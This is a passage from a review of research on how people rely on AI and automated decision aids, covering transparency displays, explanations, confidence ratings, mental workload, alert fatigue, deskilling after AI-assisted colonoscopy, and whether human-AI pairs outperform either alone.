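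The benefit also varies with the user. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) used the same kind of mission and compared no, medium and high transparency. Attention control capacity is, roughly, a person's ability to focus on what matters and ignore the rest. Greater transparency made people with higher capacity more accurate but did not help people with lower capacity. A designer who knew only the average result might wrongly expect every user to gain a little.

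Accuracy also depends on how much time people have to decide. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had either 25 or 12 seconds. The more transparent display improved accuracy, but it did not make up for the harm done by the shorter limit. People need time to read an explanation and compare it with the case, and this extra time matters for mental workload as well as accuracy.

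Most of this work used one artificial task, usually with students, and the program's mistakes were unusually easy to detect. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, the program either left out a hazard that was visible on the map or miscalculated the hazard's effect. A careful person could find such an error by comparing two parts of the screen, but a radiologist looking at a scan that a program has marked wrongly has no second display that contains the answer.

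### Three reviews

Researchers have tried at least three times to work out what the experiments say together, and the results range from encouraging to sceptical.

van de Merwe and colleagues began with 1,714 search results and ended with 17 controlled experiments in safety-critical fields, more than half of them military. They sorted these by what the participants had to do. In six experiments, people responded to proposals, as a radiologist does. Three of these found that transparency helped people accept correct proposals and reject wrong ones, and one found no such effect. Results were moderately positive where people supervised a machine and could take over, and unclear where they only watched. None of the 17 found that transparency made decisions about whether to follow advice less accurate.

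Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) conducted a meta-analysis, which statistically combines results from multiple studies. Pharmer and colleagues report that the meta-analysis showed transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, and also made people depend more on the automation. But later in their paper they call the accuracy benefit small to medium, so the size of this often-cited effect is less certain than it sounds.

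Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, counts 81 studies in that meta-analysis and describes her own. She found 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured task performance. In her slides, she asks whether researchers have been comparing studies that are too different. To avoid this, she grouped experiments by how many kinds of information they gave to one group and withheld from the other. One of the resulting analyses covered ten studies, and she concludes in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* that it gives no grounds for saying that transparency improves performance on average in comparable studies.

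### Why the reviews disagree

Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because failing to show an average gain does not show that there is none. Rajabiyazdi used a method that assumes the true effect varies between studies. With only ten studies and widely varying effects, this method can produce a range of plausible averages that includes both zero and a useful improvement. Her result weakens the claim that transparency works in general, but it is compatible with large benefits in some settings.

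The reviewers also drew on experiments that made different comparisons. Some experiments compared a full display with a nearly bare one, while others added a single item to an already informative display. The first kind will probably show larger effects, so the average in a review that mixes the two depends on the proportion of each. Rajabiyazdi says the larger meta-analysis did not specify its basis of comparison.

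Tasks differ just as much. Someone who must accept or reject a proposal can immediately use the reasons for it, but someone who only watches a self-driving vehicle has no decision for the reasons to improve. Van de Merwe and colleagues found the clearest benefits where people had something to decide, so a review with many monitoring experiments might find less benefit.

The choice of outcome measure may matter most, because overall accuracy can rise without anyone becoming better at spotting errors. If an aid is right 87% of the time in a choice between two options, and a person follows 71% of its advice, rejecting the rest at random, that person decides correctly in about 66% of cases. If they follow 80% after seeing a new display, still at random, they decide correctly in about 72%. They are no better at telling when the aid is wrong, and they accept more of its wrong advice.

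This might explain why the larger meta-analysis found gains in both accuracy and dependence. An experiment has to report acceptance of right advice and rejection of wrong advice separately to distinguish better judgement from simple agreement. If it reports only overall accuracy and the aid is usually right, a persuasive display can look like an informative one.

The underlying studies have weaknesses that no method of combining them can remove. Twelve of van de Merwe and colleagues' 17 experiments used participants who were not experts in the task, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. Rajabiyazdi found that many researchers had not reported their data in a usable form. When she presented her results, she had not yet assessed the quality of the studies or the risk that disappointing results had gone unpublished.

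### Explaining the criteria in advance

Designers can use a display to show how a system works during each decision, or they can explain the system once, before anyone uses it. Pharmer and colleagues tried both with Caskade, the program that advised students which way to steer a ship.

In an earlier study, Wickens and colleagues had used a version of Caskade with two criteria: safety (how much room a turn would leave between the ships) and efficiency (how far it would take the student's ship off course). That version left out the pass-behind rule that students had learned, which Pharmer and colleagues added as a third criterion. The new version gave each direction a penalty between 0 and 1 on each criterion and recommended the direction with the lower total. The researchers told 72 students about the three criteria before they started, but not about the formula.

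This gave students a better reason to accept a surprising recommendation. When Caskade advised a left turn, against the rule, they knew its calculation already included the rule. Reported compliance with advice to turn was 72%, compared with 66% in the earlier study, and acceptance of wrong advice was 68%, compared with 85%. The drop in acceptance of wrong advice is more promising, because it means that compliance did not rise through students following all advice. Even so, these students accepted right and wrong advice at nearly the same rate.

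The comparison is weak because every student in the new experiment received the explanation. The comparison group came from another study and had also used a different algorithm. The change in behaviour could have come from the explanation, advice that now agreed better with the rule, or differences between the two groups of students.

Inconsistencies in the paper's figures add to the doubt. The paper attributes the higher compliance mainly to advice to turn left, which students followed 61% of the time, compared with a reported 48% in the earlier study. But its introduction gives the earlier figure as 63%, which would mean there was no improvement. The paper also contradicts itself on whether the ships passed at safer distances than in the earlier study. Explaining the criteria beforehand is sensible and takes little effort, but this experiment doesn't establish that it works. A better test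 would give two groups the same program and explain the criteria to only one of them.

In *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) told some participants, but not others, about a real bias in a simulated machine-learning model before everyone watched it work. The information made no difference to how much people said they trusted the model. The researchers suggest that people develop trust mainly by watching how a system performs. Participants made no decisions with the model, so the study provides little evidence about reliance.

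### Confidence ratings

In their second experiment, Pharmer and colleagues gave 56 students the explanation of the criteria and showed half of them a confidence rating beside each recommendation. The ratings were lower when the advice was more likely to be wrong.

The ratings had no detectable effect. Students who saw them followed 75% of the advice to turn, and those who didn't followed 72%. Students who saw the ratings accepted 61% of the wrong advice, compared with 51% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the ratings helped students catch errors. The two groups did not differ reliably in their trust in the program or in the safety of their turns.

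One possible reason is that the displayed confidence varied much less than the program's accuracy. Caskade was always right on easy problems, where it showed students a confidence of 75% to 80%, but right only 59% of the time on hard ones, where it showed 65% to 69%.

A more basic reason is that students had no grounds for rejecting even low-rated advice unless they could do better than 59% alone. At most, a low rating was a reason to look harder, but students had only eight seconds to pause the simulation and choose a turn.

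*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports a similar result with a simpler rating, which showed the program as either "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When the program was only somewhat confident, students took longer and rejected more of its advice, both wrong and right. Overall, their decisions were no better than those of students without ratings. The paper also describes a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots received advice about ice forming on the aircraft. A display of the program's current confidence made them less prone to automation bias, but many came to disagree whenever confidence was low, even though the advice was sometimes correct.

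A confidence rating sorts advice into more and less reliable groups, but it does not show which recommendations in the less reliable group are wrong. The rating would help most where the program is right less often in that group than the person would be unaided, because the person should then take over.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Much of the evidence so far comes from students. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) is especially useful because its three studies tested licensed operating crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The automation in these studies took actions as well as giving advice, so the results are relevant to decision support mainly as a comparison.

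The first two studies concerned small automatic devices spread around the plant, such as controllers and the interlocks that block unsafe actions. The researchers showed the devices' activity, which is normally largely hidden, beside the relevant components on the crew's displays, and added detailed displays and spoken messages. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that crews responded faster to disturbances and detected more deviations from normal operation. Crews' self-reported situation awareness did not measurably improve when the messages said only what had failed. It improved only in the second study, when the messages also said why.

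In the third study, a program carried out the start-up procedure for the whole plant, and separate screens showed what it was doing and had done. The benefits disappeared, and crews with the extra screens did no better at reaching their goals than crews without them. They also detected fewer deviations and checked less information about the plant.

Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that designers should be cautious about extending the principle to automation that takes over procedures. Van de Merwe and colleagues also point to the displays, because crews had to follow both the plant and the program, and the separate screens may have drawn their attention away from the plant. The third study changed both the kind of automation and where the information appeared, so we can't tell from it which change was responsible. If placement matters, a radiologist might make better use of a reason shown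 next to the suspicious spot than one shown in a separate window.

### Reasons from machine-learning systems

Engineers know the rule an interlock follows, so a designer can show what it is doing. A neural network has no such rule to show, so designers often add a second procedure that estimates how much each input contributed to one of the network's outputs. For a program that values flats, the explanation might be a bar chart showing that floor area raises the estimate and a noisy street lowers it. Researchers call this a local explanation because it concerns one output and not the whole model. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, note that such explanations only approximate the model and may be incomplete or misleading.

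In the influential paper *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge the tone of reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's recommendations improved people's results, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. The models and explanation methods are now old, so the experiment is mainly of interest for what it found about people.

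Rajabiyazdi tested explanations on an industrial task in which 24 chemical engineering students used a machine-learning aid to judge whether parts of a hydraulic system needed replacing. The students saw a graph of how much each measurement counted, the decision rules the model had applied, or both. She found no evidence that these explanations improved the students' reliance, trust, performance or workload. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

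Matschak and colleagues studied how explanations affect decisions. Their 200 online participants classified prices with an AI's help, and some also saw local explanations. The researchers separately counted how often people dropped a wrong answer for the AI's right one and how often they dropped a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Overall accuracy can miss these changes because they can cancel out.

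Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. People who found the AI more transparent were, other things being equal, less likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong one. But they also thought the AI was more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes were associated with giving up right answers more often. Explanations thus seemed to both encourage and discourage scrutiny. The study found no comparable effects on how often people corrected their own mistakes with the AI's help.

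This account is plausible, but part of it rests on correlations. The researchers controlled who saw an explanation, but not how competent or responsible people then thought the AI was. People may have decided to follow the AI first and described it as competent afterwards. The finding about responsibility is more novel, because it suggests that an explanation can make people feel less answerable for a decision that is still formally theirs.

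### When an explanation exposes an error

An explanation can help a person catch wrong advice only if it tends to look different when the advice is wrong, and if the person can recognise the difference. The first condition fails if the chart for the overvalued flat looks just like the chart for a correctly valued one, with floor area pushing the price up in each. The second fails if the chart includes a "garden" that a local estate agent would know is a shared car park, but the person reading it is new to the town.

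The first condition is stricter than it seems. A person using the aid in the earlier example, which is right in 87 of 100 two-way choices, might follow its advice except when the explanation seems flawed. That person will sometimes reject correct advice, because the explanation is only approximate or because they misread it.

| Explanations that appear flawed | Right decisions in 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 87 |
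| 8 of the 13 for wrong advice, 4 of the 87 for right advice | 91 |
| 4 of the 13 for wrong advice, 9 of the 87 for right advice | 82 |

In the last row, flaws appear about three times as often in explanations of wrong advice as in explanations of right advice, so they are a clue to error. But people who reject advice because of them do worse than if they ignored the explanations and followed all the advice, because there is much more right advice to reject by mistake. With this aid, rejecting flawed-looking advice improves decisions only if apparent flaws are nearly seven times as common when the advice is wrong (87 divided by 13). The required ratio rises with the aid's accuracy. For an aid that is right 65% of the time, it is only about two.

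The experiments broadly fit this explanation. The vehicle displays worked fairly well because anyone who compared them with the map could see the program's mistakes. Caskade's confidence ratings gave students nothing to compare with the ships' positions. If a coloured map on a mammogram highlights the scar from an old operation, a radiologist who knows about the operation can see that the program is wrong. When the map highlights a harmless cluster of calcium deposits, it shows only that the program flagged the cluster as suspicious, which the radiologist already knew from the program's mark.

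An explanation that persuades without informing can sometimes help. The Danish doctors who ignored an accurate tool might have treated patients better if a plausible explanation had persuaded them to use it, even if the explanation gave no clue to the tool's errors. But the same explanation would also persuade doctors who already relied on the tool too much, and its effect would be strongest in the cases where they most needed to doubt the tool. This problem is more pressing with language models, which can write fluent reasons for almost any answer.

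One way to avoid the problem is to separate the information from the recommendation. *Deciphering automation transparency* notes that earlier experiments presented the two together, which may have encouraged automation bias, and suggests that it may be better to give people only the information and let them decide. In the vehicle task, that would mean showing how each storm affects each vehicle without recommending a vehicle. Other designs keep the recommendation but show only part of the explanation, or make people commit to their own answer first.

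## When does an AI adviser lighten mental work, and when does it add to it?

A radiologist who checks an AI's explanation against the image does extra work, although the software is often bought to save work. *Effectiveness of AI-based decision support systems in work environment* (Buschmeyer, Zenner and Hatfield, 2024) reviewed 44 articles on experiments in which experts made professional decisions with AI advice. Designers intend these systems to reduce experts' cognitive load, but the review found too little research to tell whether they do. The effect is hard to determine partly because advice removes some tasks and creates others, and partly because researchers can't measure mental effort directly.

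### Measuring mental effort

The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, which Hart and Staveland published in 1988. After a task, the person rates it from 0 to 100 on six scales. On the performance scale, 0 means complete success and 100 means failure, so a higher rating means more load on all six scales. From each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, the person then picks the one that contributed more to the load. Each scale's weight is the number of times they picked it, from 0 to 5.

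The table shows invented ratings for a radiologist who read mammograms one morning without AI and another morning with it. For simplicity, her weights are the same on both days.

| Scale | Weight | Rating without AI | Rating with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 70 | 60 |
| Physical demand | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Time pressure | 3 | 60 | 70 |
| Performance | 4 | 30 | 30 |
| Effort | 2 | 65 | 65 |
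| Frustration | 1 | 40 | 60 |

The overall score is a weighted mean. For the morning without AI, it is (5 × 70 + 0 × 10 + 3 × 60 + 4 × 30 + 2 × 65 + 1 × 40) ÷ 15 = 820 ÷ 15, or about 55. The score for the morning with AI is the same. With AI, the radiologist had less thinking to do but felt more rushed and annoyed. A researcher who reported only the overall score would conclude that the software had made no difference.

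People also fill in the questionnaire from memory after the task, so their answers may not reflect five exhausting minutes in an otherwise easy hour. To measure load during the work, researchers can add a second task, such as pressing a pedal whenever a tone sounds. If the radiologist responds more slowly, the images are probably taking up more of her attention. But the second task adds to her load, and she can keep up with it by neglecting the images. Listening for a tone may also interfere too little with looking at images for her response times to show how hard she is looking.

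Measuring pupil size avoids both problems. Pupils widen slightly with mental effort, and a camera can record this from moment to moment without interrupting anyone. But pupils respond much more strongly to light, which makes effort hard to measure in someone who looks at bright images in a dark room. Excitement and some medicines also widen them.

Measured mental load can fall because the software has taken over some of the work or because nobody is doing it. A radiologist who stops searching the unmarked parts of an image will report less mental demand, respond sooner to a tone played during the task and have narrower pupils. A lower load is an improvement only if accuracy holds up, particularly in cases where the software is wrong.

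### What advice removes and what it adds

Suppose a program recommends drug doses for hospital patients. It saves the doctor from having to search the record for the latest kidney test, calculate a dose from the patient's weight, and remember which drugs interact.

The doctor now has other tasks. Someone must notice if the program stops receiving test results (monitoring). The doctor may need to compare the patient's weight used by the program with the one in the notes (checking), or work out why the program's dose differs from the one they had in mind (reconciling a disagreement). They may also have an explanation to read, and will probably have to dismiss warnings about drug interactions that don't matter for this patient.

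A doctor who checks a program's recommended dose by repeating the whole calculation saves no effort. Accepting the dose without reading it saves the most effort, but also leaves the doctor most exposed to the program's errors. The program saves a little effort on every patient, but disagreements with it tend to arise over difficult patients, when the doctor is already thinking hard. It can therefore reduce the average mental load while increasing the load when it is already highest.

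A screening service can avoid some readings entirely by using an AI score to decide how many radiologists look at each exam. Where the same person still makes every decision, the effect on mental work depends on what they have to do with the information displayed. Extra information does not always slow people down, since people in the vehicle experiments decided faster with the fuller displays. But some kinds of help take more effort to use than others.

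Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared six kinds of help in an experiment on planning meals for diabetes. Their 108 participants answered 20 questions, first alone, then with an AI's answer, and then with one of the six kinds of help. People who received written explanations rated the system as more complex afterwards than before. The researchers also calculated how much information each kind of help gave people to process. Questions from the AI, meant to make people reflect, scored highest but brought no significant gain in accuracy. A display of confidence levels had one of the lowest scores, and accuracy rose significantly with it.

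These results are suggestive at best. Only 18 people used each kind of help, so a real benefit from the reflective questions could easily have gone undetected. The information score comes from a formula and does not measure anyone's effort. The confidence ratings in the ship experiment, which were just as quick to read, had no detectable effect.

### More automation, and what happens when it fails

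The relation between effort and performance is clearer in older research on automation. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the two rankings agreed. Tau is 1 when the rankings match perfectly and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

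| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Self-reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Performance on a second task while the automation works | 8 | 0.29 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation clearly improved routine performance, but it left people less able to take over when the automation failed. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall farther.

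The evidence that automation reduces mental workload is mixed. Self-reported workload fell with more automation in six experiments, stayed the same in four and rose in two, and the average effect narrowly missed statistical significance. Performance on a second task improved in three experiments and did not change in the other five. *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload* describes production lines where higher levels of automation reduced operators' workload but also their ability to respond quickly and accurately to unusual situations.

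Onnasch and colleagues concluded that the costs become serious at the boundary between analysing a situation and choosing an action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, compared with −0.34 overall. Their explanation is that people who choose an action themselves have to understand the situation, and they remember what they have worked out better than what they have been told. A doctor who is told to give 50 mg can skip that thinking, and will be less prepared if the program fails an hour later.

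The idea is plausible, but the figure of −0.90 is based on less evidence than it seems. Only two of the six experiments supplied a result for performance after a breakdown, and both came from members of the team that wrote the meta-analysis. Onnasch and colleagues also found the dividing line by searching their data for a pattern, so new experiments need to confirm it.

The result is also hard to apply to advice because the automation in these experiments failed by stopping completely, after which people had to do the task by hand. An AI adviser more often fails by giving a wrong recommendation that looks like any other. Onnasch and colleagues counted failures to notice such errors under situation awareness. Of the three boundary-crossing experiments that measured situation awareness, one found a loss and two found no effect. There is therefore stronger evidence that recommendations leave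 people unprepared to work alone than that they make people miss bad advice.

Onnasch and colleagues found no level of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks, so a hospital can't avoid the trade-off by choosing a medium level. They doubt general rules that medium automation is best. Their narrower advice is that people who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

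### When checking isn't worth the user's time

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat reliance on an AI as a choice. People engage with a task when the likely benefit seems worth the effort, and otherwise accept the AI's answer. On this view, someone who accepts wrong advice may have judged that checking it wasn't worthwhile, and may not be gullible or overly impressed by technology.

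Suppose advice is wrong 5% of the time. Checking it takes the user 5 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and each uncaught error adds 60 minutes to the user's work later. A check then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.80 × 60 = 2.4 minutes but takes 5, so a user who counts only their own time will skip it.

If an error means an extra week in hospital, however, the same check saves the patient nearly seven hours on average. That would easily justify spending five minutes on it, but the person doing the check gets little of the benefit.

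| Change to the example | Minutes saved by the check, on average | Minutes spent on the check | User's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 5 | Skip it |
| Check takes 2 minutes | 2.4 | 2 | Check |
| Error costs the user 150 minutes | 6.0 | 5 | Check |
| Advice is wrong 12% of the time | 5.8 | 5 | Check |

A good explanation can lighten mental work by making an AI's advice easier to check. If a dosing program displays the patient weight it used beside the weight in the notes, the user can compare them in a few seconds instead of searching for them. An explanation that takes as long to verify as the original problem takes to solve saves no work. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea by asking people to solve mazes with a simulated AI, and found that the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the size of the reward all affected how much people overrelied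 on the AI.

The last row implies that a more accurate adviser can lead to more mistakes. When advice is wrong 12% of the time and the user checks it, a fifth of the errors get through, so 2.4% of decisions are wrong. When advice is wrong only 5% of the time but the user stops checking, all the errors get through and 5% of decisions are wrong, about twice as many. This may help explain why people in the vehicle experiments tended to accept the rare errors of the program that was right 90% of the time.

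Few people know an adviser's error rate, and nobody does this calculation before each decision. Many doctors also count harm to a patient as harm to themselves, which gives them more reason to check. When the AI gave a wrong answer, Chen, Luo and Sra's participants gave up their own correct answer nearly half the time. We can't tell from the cost-benefit account alone how many of them weighed the effort of checking and how many simply believed the AI.

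The account is still useful because it explains why telling people to be more careful often helps less than expected. Telling them to check every recommendation adds to their workload without making each check quicker or more rewarding.

### False alarms

Some of the added work comes from alerts that turn out not to matter. In a colonoscopy, for example, a doctor passes a camera into the patient's bowel, then slowly withdraws it while looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyzes the camera's live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth.

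*Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review of such systems, reports that withdrawing the colonoscope took 9 seconds longer with AI and that doctors removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, growths whose removal does little to prevent cancer. The review treats the added time as trivial but not the extra removals, which can mean unnecessary procedures, laboratory costs and anxious patients. The software was marking real polyps, but these marks were unhelpful and created work both during and after the colonoscopy.

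An AI adviser can also try a doctor's patience. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, report that some doctors found the software's sound signal especially disturbing, and that false marks could be exhausting. People who receive many unimportant alerts may come to ignore important ones too, which is known as alert fatigue.

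Most of a system's alerts can be false even if it is fairly accurate. Suppose hospital software warns nurses when a patient is likely to deteriorate. Of 1,000 patients, 10 will deteriorate, and the software catches nine. It also raises a false alarm for 5% of the other 990, or about 50 patients. The nurses get about 59 warnings, and only nine are real. If each warning takes ten minutes to check, the nurses spend more than eight hours on false alarms.

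If the nurses grow tired of this and respond to only half the warnings, roughly at random, they will find only four or five of the nine patients, although the software still catches 90% in a test. A stricter setting might catch only eight patients, but if it gave so few false alarms that the nurses responded to every warning, they would find all eight. A manufacturer that reports only how many cases its software detects leaves out how nurses respond to the warnings, which also affects how many patients they find.

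### The Polish colonoscopy study

Bainbridge expected people who rely on a machine to lose the skill of working without it. The best-known recent evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, 2025). The study covered four Polish centres that introduced detection software at the end of 2021. In a trial that followed, the date determined whether the software was on, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

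The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after that point, to give doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been in practice for almost 28 years on average.

Before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. After its introduction, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it. The fall of 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5, persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

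They suggest that regular use of AI makes people less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. Two earlier experiments they cite make this credible. In one, doctors' eyes moved less across the bowel wall when software was marking polyps. In the other, people reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support. But both experiments point to a lapse of attention, which can begin as soon as the software is switched on and end just as fast, whereas losing a skill is slower and harder to reverse.

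### How much the fall in detection can prove

The number of colonoscopies, as well as the use of AI, changed between the two periods the study compared. It rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that a heavier workload might have left doctors rushed or tired. He also pointed out that three months is a short time in which to lose a skill built up over 27 years.

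His point about workload is weaker than it looks. The study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, and Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more diagnostic patients from the waiting list. The doctors may therefore have done more diagnostic colonoscopies without doing more colonoscopies overall. Patients from the waiting list may also differ from earlier patients in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. They did not know the reason for the colonoscopy in 37% of cases.

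Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The analysis adjusted for age only by separating patients under 60 from the rest, so it may have missed some of this difference. But the second group included more men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised detection.

The fall was uneven. Among the five women in the study, detection without AI dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. Among the 14 men, it dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

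In the colonoscopies with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had the software, although the difference was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues see this as a warning about earlier trials. If working with AI on some days makes doctors worse on others, trials that compare the two will exaggerate the benefit of AI. But detection would also have fallen, with or without AI, if something else had made adenomas rarer or harder to find after the software was introduced, and these figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

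It is also unclear how much harm the fall did. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about six per 100 colonoscopies. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking, which might have shown whether they were searching less carefully or just faster.

The effect may still be real. A drop of about a fifth in detection would be serious, and a cautious hospital might act on the possibility. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling in only this one study, which it treats as an early signal.

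### Later evidence

Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they had it, and after it was removed. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp that looked 5 mm or larger. This measure is less established than adenoma detection because doctors judge the size by eye.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
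|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. This comparison is difficult to interpret for the inexperienced doctors because they were still learning, and improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss caused by the software. Their final phase began, on average, more than a year after their first colonoscopies in the study.

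The experienced doctors resemble the Polish ones more closely, and they showed no clear loss. But the margin of uncertainty includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall among the Polish doctors. The experienced doctors also gained nothing measurable from the software while it was on, and if they largely ignored it, they had no reason to lose any skill.

The two studies, which share an author (Yuichi Mori), also measured different things, as Pedersen and colleagues emphasise. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Both results could be right if doctors who use AI get into the habit of searching less carefully, and lose that habit once they stop using it.

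A third study is more reassuring for doctors who continue using AI. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed a centre that had put the software in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, adenoma detection without AI did not decline. Doctors with high detection rates at the start kept improving, while those with lower rates showed no significant change. The analysis covered 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), but patients were not randomly assigned to rooms. Gains from three years of experience could also have hidden a small loss of skill from using AI.

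Beginners present a different problem because they don't yet have the skill to lose. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those who trained without it. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain much of the gap.

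van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, question whether "deskilling" is the right word. When a tool reliably does part of a job, they argue, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts. A doctor who leaves some of the spotting to software might look more thoroughly behind folds in the bowel. They consider this safe as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. The Polish researchers did not measure whether their doctors had become better at anything else, so this reading is as untested as the gloomier one. In their published reply, they describe their own work as "hypothesis-generating" and call for rigorous trials.

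Even an otherwise harmless shift of attention would affect how well people supervise the software, because they need the skill they now practise less to catch its mistakes. In the earlier example, a check that caught 80% of errors saved the user 2.4 minutes on average. If the user gets out of practice and catches only half, the check saves 1.5 minutes, so there is even less reason to do it.

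## Do a person and an AI decide better together than either alone?

Checking an AI's advice takes effort and practice, which are worthwhile only if decisions improve. Whether they improve depends on what they are compared with. A radiologist who works with a program may find more cancers than she would alone, but fewer than the program would have found without her. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call it augmentation when a person does better with the AI than without it. Complementarity, which they call synergy, requires the pair to do better than either would alone.

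Augmentation, where the radiologist does better with the program than without it, is enough for a hospital that must keep a radiologist in charge. If the hospital is free to choose, it should aim for complementarity, where the pair does better than either alone, because if the pair does worse than the program alone, the radiologist is making the decisions worse.

### Different errors, and a way to tell who is right

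Suppose a person and an AI each judge the same 100 cases, choosing between two options in each. The person gets 80 right and the AI gets 87 right. The less their errors overlap, the more they could gain by working together.

| Overlap in errors | Both right | Only the person right | Only the AI right | Neither right | Best possible joint result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person makes all the AI's errors | 80 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 87 |
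| They have five errors in common | 72 | 8 | 15 | 5 | 95 |
| They have no errors in common | 67 | 13 | 20 | 0 | 100 |

If the person makes every error the AI makes, they cannot correct any of its answers. If the two share only five errors, the person could correct the other eight cases that the AI gets wrong. To do so, the person needs some way to tell who is right in the 23 cases where the two disagree.

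If the person always defers to the AI, the pair gets 87 right, the same as the AI alone. If they settle each disagreement by coin toss, the pair gets about 83 or 84. To beat the AI, the person has to settle at least 16 of the 23 disagreements correctly, which is hard for someone whose first answer was wrong in 15 of them.

### What experiments up to 2023 found

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They put the results on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

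| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for tasks of choosing among options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for tasks of creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
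| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but a person and an AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, which made up about 85% of the results. The apparent gain in creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

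One experiment in the collection shows why it matters whether the person or the AI is better to start with. It used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy it. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

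Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That may be true, but a simpler reason to expect the same pattern is that the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Someone who is better than the AI can match the better of the two by ignoring all advice, so any good use of advice is a gain, but someone who is worse has to give up their own opinion in most disagreements just to match the AI.

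The averages are a poor guide to any particular system, because results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain. Explanations and confidence ratings made no significant difference overall. Only three experiments divided the work between person and AI in advance, and their average result (0.22) is too uncertain to show a gain or a loss.

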